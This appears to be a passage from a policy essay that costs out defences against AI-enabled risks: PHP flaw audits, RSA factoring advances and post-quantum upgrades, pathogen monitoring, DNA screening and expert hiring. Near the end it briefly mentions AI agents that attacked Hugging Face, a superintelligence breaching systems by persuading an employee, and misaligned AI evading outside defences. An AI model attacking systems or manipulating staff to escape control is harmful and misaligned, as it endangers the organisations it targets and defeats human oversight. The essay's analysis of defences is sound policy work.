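The search pays if the chance that criminals would have found the flaws first is more than 10%. That seems likely when criminals can use similar AI models. But if word leaks early or owners are slow to update, and attacks do $2.25 billion of damage instead of $50 million, the chance has to exceed 50%.

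The attempt on 17 October could support either side, because Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker knew about the flaws. If the attacker had found them independently, the researchers found them only just in time. If somebody had leaked them, the researchers' search made the attempt possible.

Finding flaws was also not the main bottleneck. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years. If an AI company donates an audit to such a team but no money for repairs, it may only lengthen a list of known problems that would be useful to an attacker who stole it.

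So a search like this is no-regret only if researchers tell the maintainers privately, few other people know, the fix is ready before the announcement, and owners install it quickly. Hosting companies can install a fix for thousands of customers at once, as DreamHost did across its whole network, but Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP.

One round of repairs isn't enough, either. On 26 October, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a further flaw that would not get an emergency fix. Another flaw followed a month later, and *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described it as reopening the original route. A budget for hardening software therefore has to cover years of maintenance.

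### Replacing encryption before anyone breaks it

RSA, a common form of encryption, relies on multiplication being easy but hard to reverse. The owner of a key multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone who worked out the primes could read the owner's messages or forge the owner's signature. Longer numbers, measured in bits, are harder to factor.

The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September (Cook, *New RSA number factored*, 2026). On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help and published its two primes in *RSA-896* (2026). The work took ten days on up to 2,048 AI chips, equivalent to about 30 years on one chip, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026).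 At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $500,000.

A 1024-bit key should take about 30 times as much work, or roughly $16 million at the same price. Weis said such keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of chips (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind made attacks on 1024-bit keys cheaper still (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

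Most website owners could ignore all this. *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) reports that websites began to abandon 1024-bit keys more than a decade ago and now use at least 2048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as Weis's number. The people who upgraded were following a routine schedule, without Claude in mind, and it happened to protect them from an advance they could not have predicted.

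The same upgrade is worth more as attacks get cheaper. Suppose a hospital can replace its old keys for $1 million, and a break-in through those keys would cost it $20 million.

| Chance of a break-in each year | Chance over ten years | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | $1 million |
| 1% | 10% | $1.9 million |
| 5% | 40% | $8 million |

At the lowest rate, the hospital only breaks even on the upgrade. If AI makes a break-in ten times as likely, the upgrade returns eight times its cost, even without a catastrophe.

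#### The much larger upgrade

Longer encryption keys would not help for long against a large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster. Governments therefore want to move to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics. The White House budget office's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) roughly estimates that moving the US government's priority systems, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. Taxpayers will pay for this, while companies, hospitals and local governments pay for their own upgrades.

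Much of the money would go toward replacing equipment that can't accept new encryption. Some of that equipment would have needed replacing anyway, so the extra cost may be lower than the total.

The encryption upgrade can pay for itself even if AI adds no risk, but only if somebody builds a quantum computer large enough to break today's encryption while the secrets still matter. Some experts expect one within 10 to 20 years. Spies can copy encrypted files now and read them later, so waiting until the computer exists would be too late to protect medical records or the names of informants. If breaking the government's encryption would do $100 billion of damage, spending $7.1 billion to prevent it is worthwhile as long as the chance of a break-in would otherwise be at least 7.1%.

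AI has strengthened the case for upgrading cryptography. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had helped researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the public was in no immediate danger, but both companies will finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Keeping the details secret is sensible, but it makes the urgency hard for anyone else to judge.

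Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order had already moved the US government's main deadline for the switch from 2035 to 2030. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives a deadline of 2030 or 2031 for high-value systems, depending on their use.

#### How the upgrade could backfire

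A hurried buyer could replace one weak system with another. In November Anthropic shared a theoretical attack on the lattice mathematics behind two of the new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The panel expects the attack to improve, but it may never threaten the standards in practice.

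CIRG still recommends continuing the upgrade, because a quantum computer could break today's systems far more easily. It also recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so their owners can swap methods quickly. That flexibility is worth paying for because some devices have their cryptography set at the factory, and gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, warns that a bad choice when buying them could mean expensive replacements later. A government that bought millions of such devices to meet the 2030 deadline might have to replace them.

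Upgrades can also interrupt services. OMB points out that a system with the new encryption may fail to connect to one without it, and many systems are built to send nothing when they can't connect securely. A large bank can test for this in advance, but a small water company may not have the staff to do so. A security executive quoted by Otto expects organisations like the water company to struggle most.

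### Watching for pathogens and screening DNA orders

Disease monitoring is useful every year. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the health service offered children booster vaccines before the city had any known case of paralysis. The same laboratories could detect an engineered virus, whether or not its maker had used AI.

The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that countries needed to spend about $31 billion a year on pandemic preparedness, including monitoring. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid would cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. If a pandemic that bad arrives once a century, the average loss is $138 billion a year, so preparedness pays for itself if it prevents 22% of the loss, even without counting deaths. Preventing that much seems achievable, though the figure doesn't show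 whether sewage monitoring or hospital capacity would prevent more loss per dollar.

Taxpayers would fund most of this, with aid for countries that can't afford it. Monitoring can harm the country that reports first. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries quickly banned travellers from southern Africa. A health minister who remembers that has a reason to delay the next announcement. Compensating countries that report early would make the system more reliable, and the system's cost should include that compensation.

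DNA screening is harder to justify on the strict test. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen and has a legitimate reason for the order. This would be a valuable safeguard if AI could guide a novice through the rest of the work. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how often people would attempt a biological attack without AI's help, and few such attempts are on record. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, but the FBI concluded that the spores came from a government laboratory, so screening DNA orders would not have prevented the attack.

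Screening takes up companies' staff time and delays their customers' orders. Careful companies may also lose business to ones that don't check, and screening would then add expense without much reducing the danger. A rule that covered every supplier would remove that problem. Advocates often present monitoring and screening together, and the package may well be no-regret because monitoring is so useful, but screening on its own looks more like a low-regret measure.

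### Technical experts in government

The encryption upgrade also gives some idea of how a shortage of experts can hinder preparation. *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined 24 federal agencies and found that none had fully prepared. The reasons included a lack of cryptography expertise, poor procedures for finding vulnerable encryption, and a lack of testing plans. GAO had finished a confidential version with 89 recommendations in September 2025, and some agencies may have improved since then.

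If each of the 24 agencies hired two cryptographers at a total cost of $300,000 a year per person, they would cost $144 million over ten years, about 2% of the $7.1 billion upgrade. They would pay for themselves if they cut the bill by that much, perhaps by spotting equipment that didn't need replacing or a contractor who was overcharging. The case for hiring them doesn't depend on any belief about AI, but the agencies would have to find people who can do the work, and companies can usually offer them more money.

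The benefit of AI experts is less certain. As the Fable 5 case suggests, officials may not ask the experts for advice in time, and idle experts may look for things to do. Both problems are easier to manage if the experts have ordinary duties, such as buying and securing software, in years when nothing alarming happens.

| Measure | Most useful figure | Who pays | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
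| Repairing software | £92 million lost to one preventable attack on English hospitals | Maintainers, website owners and whoever funds audits | Flaws leak before the fixes are ready |
| Replacing encryption | $7.1 billion for priority US systems | Taxpayers; companies for their own systems | A rushed replacement proves weak or can't be changed |
| Monitoring pathogens | $31 billion a year for all pandemic preparedness | Taxpayers and aid donors | Countries that report early suffer travel bans |
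| Screening DNA orders | No reliable total | DNA companies and their customers | Buyers move to companies that don't screen |
| Hiring experts | About 2% of the encryption bill, in the invented example | Taxpayers | Officials ignore them or find them needless work |

### Pricing severe AI risks as insurers price terrorism

Most of these calculations depend on a guess about how much damage a disaster would do. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests a way to improve the guesses. The US government backs insurance against terrorism, and for years it has required insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. Carpenter wants the government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

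Such an exercise could show which defences are worth buying. Suppose insurers estimate that a cyberattack on hospitals would cost $8 billion, or $5 billion if the hospitals had better backups. Backups costing $30 million a year would then be worth buying if such an attack is likely more than once a century. The estimates would take some staff time, but they would also help insurers with the cyber insurance they already sell.

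Insurers can estimate the damage from a given attack without knowing how likely it is. This avoids part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody has sound probabilities for AI catastrophes, though someone still has to decide whether such an attack could plausibly happen once a century. However, insurers mainly count losses that their policies cover. They could estimate the cost of closed hospitals and ruined computers, but their totals would leave out a loss of democratic control or the death of most people. A government that relied only on these totals would spend too little on the worst cases.

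### How much these defences would do against superintelligence

People who expect superintelligence can support all these measures and still think that none of them addresses the main danger. A superintelligence could find new flaws faster than maintainers repaired old ones, or it might get in without a flaw by persuading an employee. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk of extinction above 10%, according to Stan, and updating web servers would do little to reassure anyone who shares that view.

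The events of 2026 give this argument some support. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses their models exposed had always existed, so generations of human experts missed them. The new standards were designed as the remedy, but an AI-assisted attack has already cast some doubt on the mathematics behind two of them. Defenders choose a defence because they believe it is hard to beat, and a much more capable system could prove them wrong without warning.

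One reply is that criminals and spies will use AI long before anyone builds a superintelligence, if anyone ever does. Defences that stop criminals and spies are worth having even if they would fail against something stronger. They also help against today's misbehaving AI agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were capable, but they still needed weaknesses to exploit.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many defences against a misaligned AI will lie outside the model, in the systems it would have to get through. They also argue that better AI helps people detect deception as well as practise it. The PHP audits are a modest example of AI helping defenders. But people who expect superintelligence doubt that defenders would have time to adapt.

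The other reply is that defences give people more time. If stronger security delays a dangerous system by six months, researchers could use those months to understand it, or governments could use them to agree on a pause. The delay helps little if everyone carries on as before. Stronger security could even do harm if it made hospitals and power companies feel safe enough to give AI agents more control, as levees made homeowners feel safe enough to build behind them.

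Someone who thinks the risk is high should still fix the software, because it costs little, but should object if a minister offers it as a substitute for controls on the models.
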